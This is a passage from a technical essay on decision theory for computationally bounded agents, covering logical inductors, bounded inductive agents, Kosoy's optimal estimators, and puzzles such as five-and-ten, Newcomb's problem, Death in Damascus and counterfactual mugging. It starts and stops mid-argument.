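Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same result for payoffs that are truly random and independent. In that case, the law of large numbers replaces step 2, and the conclusion holds with probability 1. The agent doesn't need to know whether a coin or a digit of pi determines a payoff. The requirement on its long-run earnings is the same either way, even if, as Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane argued, uncertainty about a coin toss differs in kind from uncertainty about a digit of pi.

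### Why extra computing can weaken the guarantee

The second guarantee requires payoffs that are random for both the agent and the hypotheses. This requirement matters when the agent has much more time than the hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses have t² steps and the agent has 4ᵗ, enough to compute the digit at position 2ᵗ. The safe option is again worth 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even rounds.

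The agent could average 0.75 by betting only on 1s. But it could also take the safe option in nearly every round and test "take the digit, promise 0.49" only in rare rounds when it has computed that the digit is 0. Each test would lower the hypothesis's record by 0.49, so the agent could reject the hypothesis forever. It would average 0.5, while an agent that couldn't compute the digits would have to average 0.6. No hypothesis with t² steps can predict the digits well enough to force the stronger agent to do better.

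An agent has no reason to choose its tests this way, but the criterion permits it. The auction avoids the problem because it takes only slightly more time than its hypotheses do. If the hypotheses run in t² steps and the auction runs in t² log t, the digits only have to be random within t² log t steps.

### What the guarantees do not cover

The criterion, the guarantees and the randomness of the payoffs all concern only the long run. If someone replaced the first trillion digits with 0s, the series would still be random by either definition.

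The share of heads in real coin tosses approaches one half at a known rate. After 10,000 tosses, it will be within 0.01 of one half about 95 per cent of the time. Neither definition of randomness implies a comparable rate for pi, so we can't tell from the theorems how many rounds the agent needs before it chooses well.

They also offer no protection in a one-off bet. The terms "random" and "predictable" apply only to a series containing the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, not to the digit by itself. Someone who treats it as a coin toss has to judge that it belongs with other remote digits.

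### How the digit's position decides the odds

The same agent may have to know the digits in one series but treat those in another as coin tosses, depending on how quickly their positions grow. Extracting the digit at position n takes about n steps, so a program can find it in time polynomial in n and write down the true sentence, either "the digit is 1" or "the digit is 0". These sentences are theorems, so by provability induction a logical inductor's prices for them on day n must approach the truth as n grows. Nobody knows a method that finds the digit at position 2ⁿ in time polynomial in n.

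A similar division applies to a bounded inductive agent, but the boundary depends on the chosen limit g(t). If a program can compute the digit within that limit, it can recommend the better option and promise its exact reward. By the first guarantee, the agent must then do as well as if it always knew the digit. The table shows the long-run results of choosing between the digit and a safe 0.6, assuming that half of the digits are 1s and that no shortcut exists for computing remote digits.

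| Position of the digit on day or in round t | Logical inductor's price for "the digit is 1" | Average reward, hypotheses limited to t² | Average reward, hypotheses limited to 4ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | tends to 1 or 0, whichever is correct | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| t³ | tends to 1 or 0, whichever is correct | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2ᵗ | tends to 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 8ᵗ | tends to 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The prices of 0.5 also require that the market's prices not help fast programs predict the digits. The rewards of 0.6 require digits that are random within the agent's slightly higher step limit. If an agent's hypotheses have t² steps, extracting the digit at position t² takes slightly more steps than the hypotheses have, but perhaps not more than the agent has, so possibly neither guarantee determines what the agent earns from the digits.

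A single digit can belong to several series. The digit at position 2¹⁰⁰ comes up on day 2 in the series at positions n¹⁰⁰ and on day 100 in the series at positions 2ⁿ. A logical inductor must learn the first series and, if the digits are pseudorandom, price the second at 50 cents. These requirements don't contradict each other, because neither applies to any particular day.

A 2026 criticism of logical induction concerns the first row of the table. Nobody knows how to guess the hundredth binary digit of pi from the previous ninety-nine. On this view, a sensible reasoner would notice that the digits have no useful pattern and keep a credence of one half until it computed the digit. Requiring a bounded intelligence to have the right value for the nth digit by day n would be an absurdly high standard.

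This overlooks the difference between digits that have no pattern and digits that the reasoner has no time to compute. A laptop computes the hundredth digit in well under a second, and a reasoner with enough time to compute the nth digit by day n has no good reason to offer even odds on it. With a safe option of 0.6, it would give up an average of 0.2 per bet by doing so. The criticism is also too broad in claiming that, for any computable series, some trader could exploit an inductor that hadn't learned it. The trader has to run in polynomial time, and nobody knows of such a trader for the digits at positions 2ⁿ.

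But the critics are right that the standard is unrealistic, because polynomial time is a very generous limit. It includes programs that take n¹⁰⁰ steps, and the series of digits at positions n¹⁰⁰ reaches the 10¹⁰⁰th digit on day 10. A logical inductor must eventually keep up with this series, although no physical computer could. One suggested remedy is to protect the inductor only against simple traders. If simple means having a short program, this wouldn't help with pi, because a short program can compute its digits. A tighter time limit would help, and Oesterheld and colleagues' framework lets the designer choose one. With a limit of t², a bounded inductive agent can treat even the digits at positions t³ as coin tosses.

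### The best estimate a fast program can make

Another approach averages over many questions of similar size instead of over a series of rounds. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduces it with a bet on a passing car's number plate, 7614829. A friend offers you ten to one that the number isn't prime. Testing this in your head is too hard, but you know that about one in 16 numbers of this size is prime. You can also check that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 24 per cent (Kosoy rounds along the way and gets 22). At ten to one, the bet is worth taking if the chance is above 9 per cent. Accepting is therefore reasonable, even though you would lose because the number is 271 × 28,099.

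Kosoy makes this precise by treating each question as a random draw. For every size k there is a probability distribution over questions x, and f(x) is the correct answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. An estimator P receives k and x and outputs a number in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every rival estimator Q that also runs in polynomial time,

average of (P − f)² ≤ average of (Q − f)² + ε(k).

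The averages cover the questions of size k, and ε(k) must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other inverse power of k. A constant estimate of one half always has a squared error of 0.25. The best estimate again depends on the available computation. A computer can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, so 24 per cent is a good estimate only for someone limited to mental arithmetic.

Kosoy proves that one half is optimal in one important case. The proof assumes a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse and never gives two inputs the same output. Someone draws two random k-bit strings, x and y, and reveals F(x) and y. The question is whether the number of positions where x and y both have a 1 is odd. If x is 1011 and y is 0110, they share a 1 only in the third position, so the answer is yes. F(x) determines x, so a logically omniscient agent would always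 know the answer.

Suppose some fast estimator had an average squared error of 0.24 instead of 0.25. If one answered yes with a probability equal to its estimate, the answer would be wrong with probability at most the square root of 0.24, and so right at least 51 per cent of the time. But by a known theorem, any fast guesser with a lasting advantage of this kind would yield a fast method for reversing F, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for advantages that shrink as slowly as some power of 1/k. So no fast program can do better here than a credence of one half, provided that one-way functions of this kind exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it.

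Optimal estimates are also well calibrated under some conditions on the resources allowed. If an estimator often gives answers between 70 and 80 per cent, the answer is yes for roughly that share of those questions. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem also differ very little on average. Coherence alone allowed an agent to have a credence of 0.5 or 0.9 in a digit, but Kosoy's definition removes that freedom in the limit when an optimal estimator exists.

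But the definition doesn't support a credence of one half in the bets on pi if each size has only one digit. Suppose the only question of size k is whether the digit at position 2ᵏ is 1. The rivals include a program that always answers 1 and one that always answers 0. For every k, one of them has an error of zero. An optimal estimator must nearly match both for large k, so its error must tend to zero. A constant estimate of one half fails because its error is always 0.25. Kosoy uses a general form of this argument to show that some problems have no optimal estimator unless it may use extra information. Bounded inductive agents don't have this difficulty, because a program that always answers 1 gains in rounds where the digit is 1 but loses in rounds where it is 0.

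The problem goes away if each size k has many questions. One could draw the position at random between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹, so that no single answer is right for every position. A constant estimate of one half would then be optimal if no program running in time polynomial in k could predict the digits noticeably better than chance.

Kosoy also shows how to find a good estimator when questions can be generated together with their answers using little computation. The method runs every program up to a certain length on a sample of solved questions and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. With programs of up to 20 bits and the sample size used in the proof, this takes about two million programs, 160,000 questions and 3.4 × 10¹¹ runs. The resulting estimator is optimal in a looser sense that allows larger errors.

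The method works for the question about hidden strings because whoever draws x and y can compute both F(x) and the answer. For a remote digit of pi, nobody knows how to quickly produce a position together with its digit. Kosoy's other existence theorem covers these questions, again in the looser sense, but its estimator receives, for each size, a short extra string that identifies the best program. The theorem provides no practical way to find that string.

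## Payoffs that depend on the agent's own choice

An agent's bet on a digit of pi does not change the digit. In some other decisions, the payoffs depend on what the agent itself will do, which is hard to compute. For example, a rival with a copy of the agent's program might work out which option the program will take and then set the payoffs.

Oesterheld and colleagues reduce this to a choice they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The safe option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same decision, picks the safe option, and 0 otherwise. So an agent that takes the risky option always gets 0.

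### Why an omniscient agent cannot choose

Suppose the agent is logically omniscient, does not randomize, and always picks the option it knows is worth more. The output of its program is a fact of logic, so the agent knows it in advance. If the output is "safe", the risky option is worth 1, so the agent takes the risky option. If the output is "risky", the risky option is worth 0, so the agent takes the safe one. Either way, it does the opposite of what it knew it would do, which is a contradiction. In the bet on pi, the agent could not follow standard theory, but here no agent can, however powerful.

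The agent would avoid the contradiction if it were unsure of its own choice. If it has credence 0.5 that it will pick the safe option, both options look worth 0.5, and it can pick either. But an indifferent agent may well take the risky option and get 0, so it needs more than consistent credences to choose well.

A bounded inductive agent learns to take the safe option in almost every round. The safe option pays 1/2 whenever the agent takes it, so the payoff guarantee from the last section requires the agent to average at least 1/2 in the long run. An agent that takes the risky option in a fraction f of the rounds earns (1 − f)/2 on average, so f has to shrink to zero.

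The agent never gives up the risky option entirely, because it has to keep testing the hypothesis "take the risky option, promise 1". With 19 tests in the first million rounds, as in the earlier example, it loses a payoff of 9.5 out of 500,000.

In all the other rounds, the risky option would have given a reward of 1 to someone whose choice did not affect the reward, and a program that can predict the agent could work this out. The criterion ignores such calculations because it counts only rewards that the agent received, and the agent gets 0 whenever it takes the risky option because it expects 1.

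### Five and ten

An agent could instead use a logical inductor to estimate the utility of each option and take the better one. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that this can fail even when the better option is obvious. Every day the agent takes either 5 or 10, and its utility is the amount divided by 10, so 0.5 or 1. It compares the inductor's expected utility given that it takes 5 with the expected utility given that it takes 10, and chooses the option with the higher value.

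These two numbers are prices of conditional contracts. The buyer of a contract on 10 pays the price today. If the agent takes 10, the contract pays the agent's utility in dollars, and if the agent takes 5, the buyer gets the price back. Traders can build such a contract from ordinary shares. To bet at a price of c that taking 10 brings a utility of 1, a trader buys one share in "the agent takes 10 and its utility is 1" and sells c shares in "the agent takes 10". If the agent takes 5, both kinds of share are worthless and nobody gains or loses.

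Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It holds the price of the contract on 5 at 50 cents and pushes the price of the contract on 10 down to almost nothing, so the agent takes 5. The contracts on 5 pay 50 cents, as the trader forecast. The contracts on 10 are void, so the trader loses nothing on its wrong forecast and can do the same the next day. Another trader may know that 10 is worth 1 and buy the cheap contracts every day, but it only gets its money back, so it never becomes rich enough to move the price.

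Garrabrant concludes that with at least one logical inductor, the agent ends up taking 5 forever. The market's error about 10 does not violate the definition of a logical inductor, because no trader can profit from a bet that is never settled. Other logical inductors lead the agent to take 10, since the outcome depends on which traders start out rich. Saying that the market's dominant trader gives the agent a preference for 5 would mean giving up on the agent's rule, which was supposed to maximize a utility that is twice as high for 10.

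In a reply to the post, cousin_it compared the problem with earlier work on agents that choose by searching for proofs. If such an agent proves that it won't take 10, it can then prove that taking 10 would bring nothing, because a false condition implies anything. The usual fix, the chicken rule, makes the agent take any action it has proved it won't take. cousin_it pointed out that an idealized agent doesn't need this rule if it has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. The fault would then lie in the approximation rather than in the ideal agent it approximates.

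Sam Eisenstat agreed that ideas from provability can solve this example. The statement "If the agent takes 10, its utility is 1" is easy to prove. If the market prices every proved statement at $1 and keeps its prices logically consistent, the contract on 10 can't be nearly worthless. But people use logical inductors for decisions in which the agent can't prove what an action will lead to and has to generalize from experience. Eisenstat therefore thinks five-and-ten illustrates a difficulty that remains in those cases.

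Another reader, William_S, asked whether a single dominant trader was a fair test. He suggested adding rich traders that bet on every action, so that the market always gives each action a probability of at least some small ε. Eisenstat answered that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to track in detail, so people have to look at worst cases. He also thought the remedy would fail, because a higher price for "the agent takes 10" settles no contracts, and the dominant trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes 10.

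A bounded inductive agent must sometimes take 10, because that is the only way to test the hypothesis "take 10, promise 1". Every test yields the promised reward, so the agent must eventually expect a reward of 1 and earn it. In the auction, a hypothesis that recommends 5 can win with a bid of 0.5 only until the hypothesis for 10 has accumulated more than 0.5 from its allowance. A hypothesis with a large balance can't block the others by forecasting that their recommendations will fail, because each hypothesis makes promises only about its own recommendations.

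### Exploring on purpose

An agent that uses a logical inductor can also try its options deliberately. In Garrabrant's version, the agent first looks up the market's price for each of its actions. If the price of "the agent takes 10" is below ε, say one cent, the agent takes 10, and it applies the same rule to 5. Otherwise it compares the two expected utilities as before. The price of "the agent takes 10" can't stay near zero, because the agent would then take 10. Contracts on 10 therefore pay out from time to time, and the dominant trader loses money on them. In the long run the agent takes 10 on all but about 1 per cent of days.

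Exploration requires an agent to take actions that it considers inferior, and one of them may be disastrous. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions and explores in 1 per cent of them will take about 100 such actions.

Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. An agent can take an action because it looks best or because the exploration rule demanded it, and other people may be able to predict the first kind of choice but not the second. He changes the utility so that it rewards the agent when the market expects it to take 5:

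utility = (amount taken + 100 × price of "the agent takes 5") / 1000

| Price of "the agent takes 5" | Utility of taking 5 | Utility of taking 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| $0 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

An agent gets 0.105 a round if it always takes 5 and the market expects it to, but only 0.01 if it always takes 10. At any given price, however, taking 10 is better by 0.005, and that difference is all the agent can learn from exploring.

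Suppose the agent begins by taking 5 on 99 per cent of days, so that the price is about 99 cents. It gets 0.104 on an ordinary day and 0.109 when it explores by taking 10, because the price doesn't reflect which days are for exploring. The agent learns that 10 is better and switches. The price then falls to about one cent and the agent's utility to about 0.011. Exploring by taking 5 now brings only 0.006, which seems to confirm that the switch was right. Although every comparison the agent made was accurate, it has lost about nine tenths of its reward.

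### Newcomb's problem

Garrabrant's example is a version of Newcomb's problem, which is named after the physicist William Newcomb and was published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. A person is offered a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the person would take both.

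Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one should expect after learning that one has taken it, recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do that nearly always get $1,000,000. Philosophers still disagree about which recommendation is right.

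If Newcomb's problem repeats and the predictor is always right, a bounded inductive agent takes only the closed box in almost every round, as evidential decision theory recommends. That choice pays $1,000,000 each time, so the payoff guarantee requires the agent to average at least that much, which it can't do if it often takes the $1,000 as well. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the agent makes this choice without calculating conditional probabilities. They know of no formal account of how to assign such probabilities in problems of this kind.

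The guarantee applies only if the option pays the stated amount every time the agent takes it, including in tests. This condition matters a lot in Garrabrant's version, where the predictor is a market. Suppose a bounded inductive agent mostly takes 5, and the market can't predict when it will test. The hypothesis "take 10, promise 0.109" promises more than the 0.105 the agent gets, and the tests pay what it promises, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent drifts towards 10, as the exploring agent did.

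In this problem, an agent does better if others can predict its tests. If it runs them in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, the market can learn the schedule. In those rounds the price of "the agent takes 5" is then close to zero, a test of 10 yields only about 0.01, and the record of the hypothesis keeps falling. The agent can then take 5 in all other rounds and keep its 0.105.

### Regret rewards the wrong behaviour

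Regret is a poor standard when payoffs depend on the agent's choice. In the adversarial offer, a deterministic agent that takes the safe option in all 10,000 rounds earns 5,000, the most that any deterministic agent can. Yet the risky option was worth 1 in every round, so the agent's regret against "always take the risky option" is 5,000. An agent that alternates between the options earns only 2,500 but has a regret of 2,500, the lowest possible for a deterministic agent. By this measure, it is better than the agent that earns twice as much.

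Oesterheld and colleagues give another example that works even if the agent randomizes. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the payoffs depend on p, the probability that the agent takes the first option. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. The agent's expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p) × p/4,

and its regret is the payoff of the second option minus this reward, which comes to p²/4.

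| Probability p of the first option | Payoff of the first option | Payoff of the second option | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret rise together. To have no regret, an agent must always take the second option, which gives it the lowest possible reward. It avoids regret by making the option it doesn't take less valuable. In another variant, both options always pay 1/4 + p/2. Every agent then has zero regret, although an agent that always takes the first option earns three times as much as one that never does.

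A causal decision theorist could defend regret here. Once the payoffs are fixed, the second option is never worse, and an agent that rejects it gives up p/4. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality, so higher earnings don't show that an agent chose rationally. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the rational choice in Newcomb's problem is controversial, and claim only that a standard should not require an agent to minimize its own reward. That seems right for an agent that will face the same problem thousands of times, because it can notice which way of choosing earns more reward.

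### The case for randomizing

An agent that can toss a coin which its opponent cannot foresee has better options. Suppose that in the adversarial offer the opponent knows the agent's program but not its random draws, and that it sets the risky payoff by running the program with draws of its own. If the agent takes the safe option with probability q, the risky option pays 1 with probability q, and the agent's expected reward is

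q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × q.

The reward is highest at q = 3/4, where it equals 0.5625. The deterministic bounded inductive agent gets at most 0.5. Low regret doesn't lead to the best mixture either, because an agent whose average regret tends to zero, as Exp4's does, has to move towards q = 1/2, where both options are worth the same and the reward is 0.5.

The Death in Damascus puzzle shows the benefit of randomizing more clearly. A man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that Death has already gone to the city where it predicts he will be tomorrow. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) scores survival as 10 and death as 0. Choosing either city with certainty scores 0, because Death predicts the choice. Tossing a fair coin scores 5 on average, if Death can predict the odds but not the toss.

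A deterministic bounded inductive agent would score 0 here in every round and still meet the criterion, because no hypothesis could do better when the agent tested it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that to predict a randomizing program, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of its random number generators, and the exact content of any camera feed or hardware noise it uses. But they don't want a definition of rationality to depend on such adversaries being rare, so the criterion allows an agent to randomize but doesn't require it to randomize well.

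A designer can get most of the benefit by listing "toss a coin" as a separate option. A hypothesis can then recommend it and promise just under 5 out of 10, and under the guarantee for random payoffs, the agent averages 5. The designer has to think of the useful mixtures in advance, which is easy with two cities but harder when the best odds are unknown.

### What ordinary learning programs do

Most work on learning from rewards assumes that the world responds to an agent's actions and not to the rule it uses to choose them. Bell and colleagues describe a case where this assumption fails. An engineer tests a self-driving car by having it choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so the comparison seems fair, and the careful style will probably do better because it causes fewer accidents. But once thousands of careful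 cars are on the road, drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off, so the careful style does worse than it did in the experiment.

Bell and colleagues study learning programs that keep a running estimate of each action's value, update it after each reward, and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. They ask which policies such a program can settle on, where a policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Their main theorem is about policies that are "ratifiable", a term from philosophy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes is the best available, given that the agent has this policy. They prove that if the program never stops exploring, increasingly favors the action with the highest estimate, and has accurate estimates in the limit, then any policy it converges to is ratifiable.

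The idea of the proof is that if some other action were better under the final policy, the program would keep trying it occasionally, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and the program would move away from that policy.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p finds that box full with probability p. A full box is worth 10, and taking the second box as well always adds 5. The average reward is 10p + 5(1 − p), so the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But if the probability that the box is full is held fixed, taking both boxes always earns 5 more, so it is the only ratifiable policy. A program that keeps exploring can therefore settle only on taking both boxes, which earns 5. If it stops exploring early, it may settle on one box, but it may also settle on a bad action in an ordinary problem because it never learns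 how good the alternatives are.

The predictor in this version knows the odds of each action but not the individual draw, so it can't foresee when the program will explore. If it instead predicted each action directly with a fixed accuracy, the problem would become an ordinary one and the program could learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for software, because anyone who reads the source code may learn the odds, but the program can still draw pseudorandom numbers.

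Some of these programs never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to flip a fair coin, which is also the best policy. A common type of program can't reach this policy because it gives one action nearly all of the probability and only rarely explores the other. Programs that shift their probabilities gradually do better. In an uneven version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which averages 6.67. In simulations, the gradual programs reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

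The programs appear to fail to converge in a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent that plays each move with the same probability as the agent. In simulations they cycled between the moves, and the cycles grew longer and longer for the type that rarely explores. Bell and colleagues conjecture that convergence is impossible in this game, but they have proved this only for another, more artificial problem with three actions.

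One way around this problem is to assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does this and tested it on Newcomb's problem with $10 in the closed box, $1 in the open one, and a predictor of adjustable accuracy. At accuracy α, always taking one box averages 10α dollars, and always taking both averages 1 + 10(1 − α) dollars. These are equal at α = 0.55. Their agent took one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it, which is the best policy in each case. However, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The experiment shows that such an agent can plan correctly once it knows how others respond to its policy, but it doesn't test whether the agent can learn this, which is where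 the programs above fail.

### Two learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma

When two learning agents play against each other, the part of each agent's environment that is hard to predict is the other agent. In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Players who learn by minimizing regret end up defecting and get 0.3 each.

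Oesterheld and colleagues prove that bounded inductive agents can do better. A player's guaranteed minimum is the most it can secure with a single fixed choice, whatever the other player does. In this game it is 0.3, from defecting. For any long-run mix of joint outcomes that gives both players more than their minimum, and any hypotheses the agents have to cover, there are two bounded inductive agents whose play converges to that mix or to one as close to it as we like. Conversely, any two bounded inductive agents that cover at least the simplest hypotheses must each average at least their minimum. This follows from applying the payoff guarantee to the hypothesis "defect, promise 0.3".

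Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems. In the well-known ones, players care about future rounds and forgo immediate gains because the other player could punish them later. Bounded inductive agents consider only the current round, so their behavior must have a different explanation.

The proof builds a suitable pair of agents. In the example, both players cooperate almost all the time if they always estimate 0.6 and follow a shared random schedule.

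- In 96 per cent of rounds, both cooperate, and neither tests any hypothesis.
- The other 4 per cent are test rounds, 1 per cent for each choice of each player. The player whose turn it is makes the scheduled choice and tests every hypothesis that recommends it and promises more than 0.6. The other player responds in the way that is worst for the tester, which in this game always means defecting.

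Each player averages 0.688, so an estimate of 0.6 is not too high. When the agent tests a hypothesis that predicts more than 0.6, it receives either 0 or 0.3, so the hypothesis's record falls by more than 0.3 each time. If the hypothesis keeps predicting that much, the agent keeps testing it and its record falls without limit. The test schedule has to be unpredictable, because otherwise a hypothesis might predict a payoff of 0 in the test rounds and a high payoff in all the others. Making the test rounds rarer brings the result closer to full cooperation.

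One hypothesis recommends defecting and promises a payoff of 1. The other player cooperates in 96 per cent of rounds, and someone who defected in one of those rounds without changing anything else would get 1. The agent never finds this out, because it tries defection only when the other player is defecting too. Cooperation depends on this bias in the agent's tests.

The construction also works for much less attractive outcomes. For example, both players could cooperate in half of the rounds and only the first in the other half. The first player then averages 0.35 and the second 0.85. Both averages are above 0.3, so some pair of bounded inductive agents converges to roughly this arrangement. Another pair cooperates in only 1 per cent of rounds and averages about 0.304 each. The theorem establishes which outcomes are possible, but not which one two agents would reach if nobody had designed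 them as a pair, and the criterion doesn't require such agents to share a schedule of tests.

What the agents would learn depends on whether they test the same choice in the same rounds. Two copies of the same deterministic program that receive the same inputs always make the same choice. Cooperation then always gives each copy a payoff of 0.7 and defection gives 0.3, so by the payoff guarantee both must average at least 0.7 and cooperate in nearly every round.

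Suppose instead that two cooperating agents test defection at separate times, and neither can predict when the other will do so. A test of defection then usually meets cooperation and yields a payoff of 1. The hypothesis "defect, promise 0.9" therefore fulfills its promise, so neither agent can keep rejecting it. Garrabrant describes the same breakdown for an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor and faces an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The agent gains from its random defections, so it defects more often. The opponent comes to expect this and defects too, but the agent sees no connection between its own choice and the opponent's prediction.

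## Committing to a policy before the digit is known

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's reward depends on how others expect it to act in the situation it is in. A reward can also depend on how the agent would have acted if a digit of pi had been different. Nesov (2009) describes such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. A reliable predictor looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. The agent knows these rules and has no reason to doubt them.

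An agent that has not computed the digit has credence one half that it is even. Agreeing to pay then has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of $0. The digit is actually 8, so once the agent has computed it, it knows that paying loses $100 and brings nothing in return.

### Whether the digit could have been odd

The argument for paying is that if the agent could rewrite its own program before it knew the digit, it would turn itself into an agent that pays. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) regard a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. A theory that recommends refusing once the agent has computed the digit fails this test.

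Wei Dai's updateless decision theory is meant to pass it. The agent uses its initial credences to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might learn. It then follows the policy, so its actions can depend on what it learns, but it never uses that information to reconsider the policy.

The argument for refusing is that the 10,000th digit of pi could never have been odd, whereas a coin that landed tails could have landed heads. Paying is supposed to be justified by the $10,000 the agent would have received if the digit were odd, but logic rules that case out. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that an updateless agent would have to keep paying even when the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

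Nesov replies that an agent's response to the impossible case can affect what it gets in the real one. The 10,001st digit is 5, so in a game about that digit the predictor has to find out whether the agent would have paid if the digit were even. Running the agent's program unchanged won't help, because the program would compute the digit and get 5. The predictor therefore replaces the result of that calculation with "even" and runs the edited program.

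Without the edit, an agent could cheat with a program that pays only if its own calculation shows that the digit is odd. If the digit is odd, an unedited run would pay, so the agent would collect $10,000. If the digit is even, the agent would refuse to pay and lose nothing, so it would average $5,000. With the edit, it gets nothing in either case.

A critic of the post asked what would happen if the predictor used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and so had to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. The critic concluded that there is no objective answer, because the result depends on how the predictor edits the program. Nesov answered that the difference is one of degree. An edit can isolate a remote digit because it has little bearing on anything else the agent knows, while making 1 an even number would disturb almost everything. This answer is convincing if the program has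 a single procedure for computing the digit, but less so if it could find the digit in a dozen ways, since the predictor would have to locate and change them all.

The predictor can avoid editing anything if it acts when nobody can compute the digit yet but everybody will be able to later. It estimates the chance that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be even, and commits to giving the agent $10 with the same probability if the digit turns out to be odd. An agent that is sure to pay averages $4.50, and one that is sure to refuse gets nothing. This version doesn't require anyone to imagine altered arithmetic, but the agent faces the same temptation to refuse once it has computed the digit.

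### A bit that the predictor cannot see

Garrabrant's first obstacle for agents that rely on a logical inductor is the five-and-ten case. His second has the structure of Nesov's problem but uses a random bit, so both values really are possible. In each round the agent learns the bit and takes 5 or 10. The predictor doesn't know the bit but is otherwise much more powerful than the agent, and can work out what the agent would do for either value.

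utility = (amount taken + bit × 100 × predictor's credence that the agent takes 5 if the bit is 0) / 1000

| Policy | Utility if the bit is 1 | Utility if the bit is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.110 − 0.100 = 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| Always take 5 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.0550 |
| Take 10 on a 1 and 5 on a 0 | 0.110 | 0.005 | 0.0575 |
| Take 5 on a 1 and 10 on a 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0075 |

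The agent nevertheless ends up taking 10 almost every time. When the bit is 1, it has no control over what it would have done if the bit were 0, so it takes the larger amount. When the bit is 0, it can't get the bonus, and taking 10 is again better by 0.005. It gives up 0.1 in half of the rounds to gain 0.005 in the other half.

Garrabrant grants that the problem may look contrived but thinks it comes up all the time, for instance in poker. People who want to be able to keep a secret have to behave the same way when they have nothing to hide. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a card game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it. Her opponent then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, her opponent can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses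 $1 each time she draws a high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows a card, p stays at one half and she loses only 25 cents a game.

### Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

A Bayesian agent could find the best policy in the table. Its current credences are its prior credences updated on what it has observed, so it can set the observation aside, return to a credence of one half in each value of the bit, and compare the policies' averages.

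A logical inductor's prices don't have this form. Its day 100 prices come from a hundred days of trading, during which some traders gained money and others lost it, rather than from adjusting the day 1 prices for the theorems proved since. Going back to day 1 would give the agent a market that has learned almost nothing and may have arbitrary prices, not a sensible reasoner who is missing only one digit.

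The early market also can't write out a complete policy for everything the later market might learn. If the agent will settle 100 yes-or-no questions, the policy needs an action for each of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations of answers. In practice, the early market has to hand control to a program that has more information and that it can't fully predict.

Garrabrant's *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tries to supply the missing prior. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that is never given any theorems. It assigns probabilities to infinite bit strings, which an agent can update by Bayesian conditioning. The attempt fails because these probabilities represent uncertainty about which mathematical theory applies, not about what a computation will output. A short program can print the digits of pi, while a string that matches pi for a long time and then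 departs from it usually needs a longer one. After enough digits, a powerful universal inductor therefore assigns high probability to pi continuing correctly, so the prior already contains the knowledge that the agent was trying to do without.

### Why a bounded inductive agent takes 10

A bounded inductive agent also tends to give up the best policy in Garrabrant's game. The argument for this uses only the two conditions set by Oesterheld and colleagues: the agent must not overestimate on average, and it must cover every hypothesis. They do not discuss this game themselves.

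Suppose the agent takes 10 on a 1 and 5 on a 0 in nearly every round, so that it averages 0.0575.

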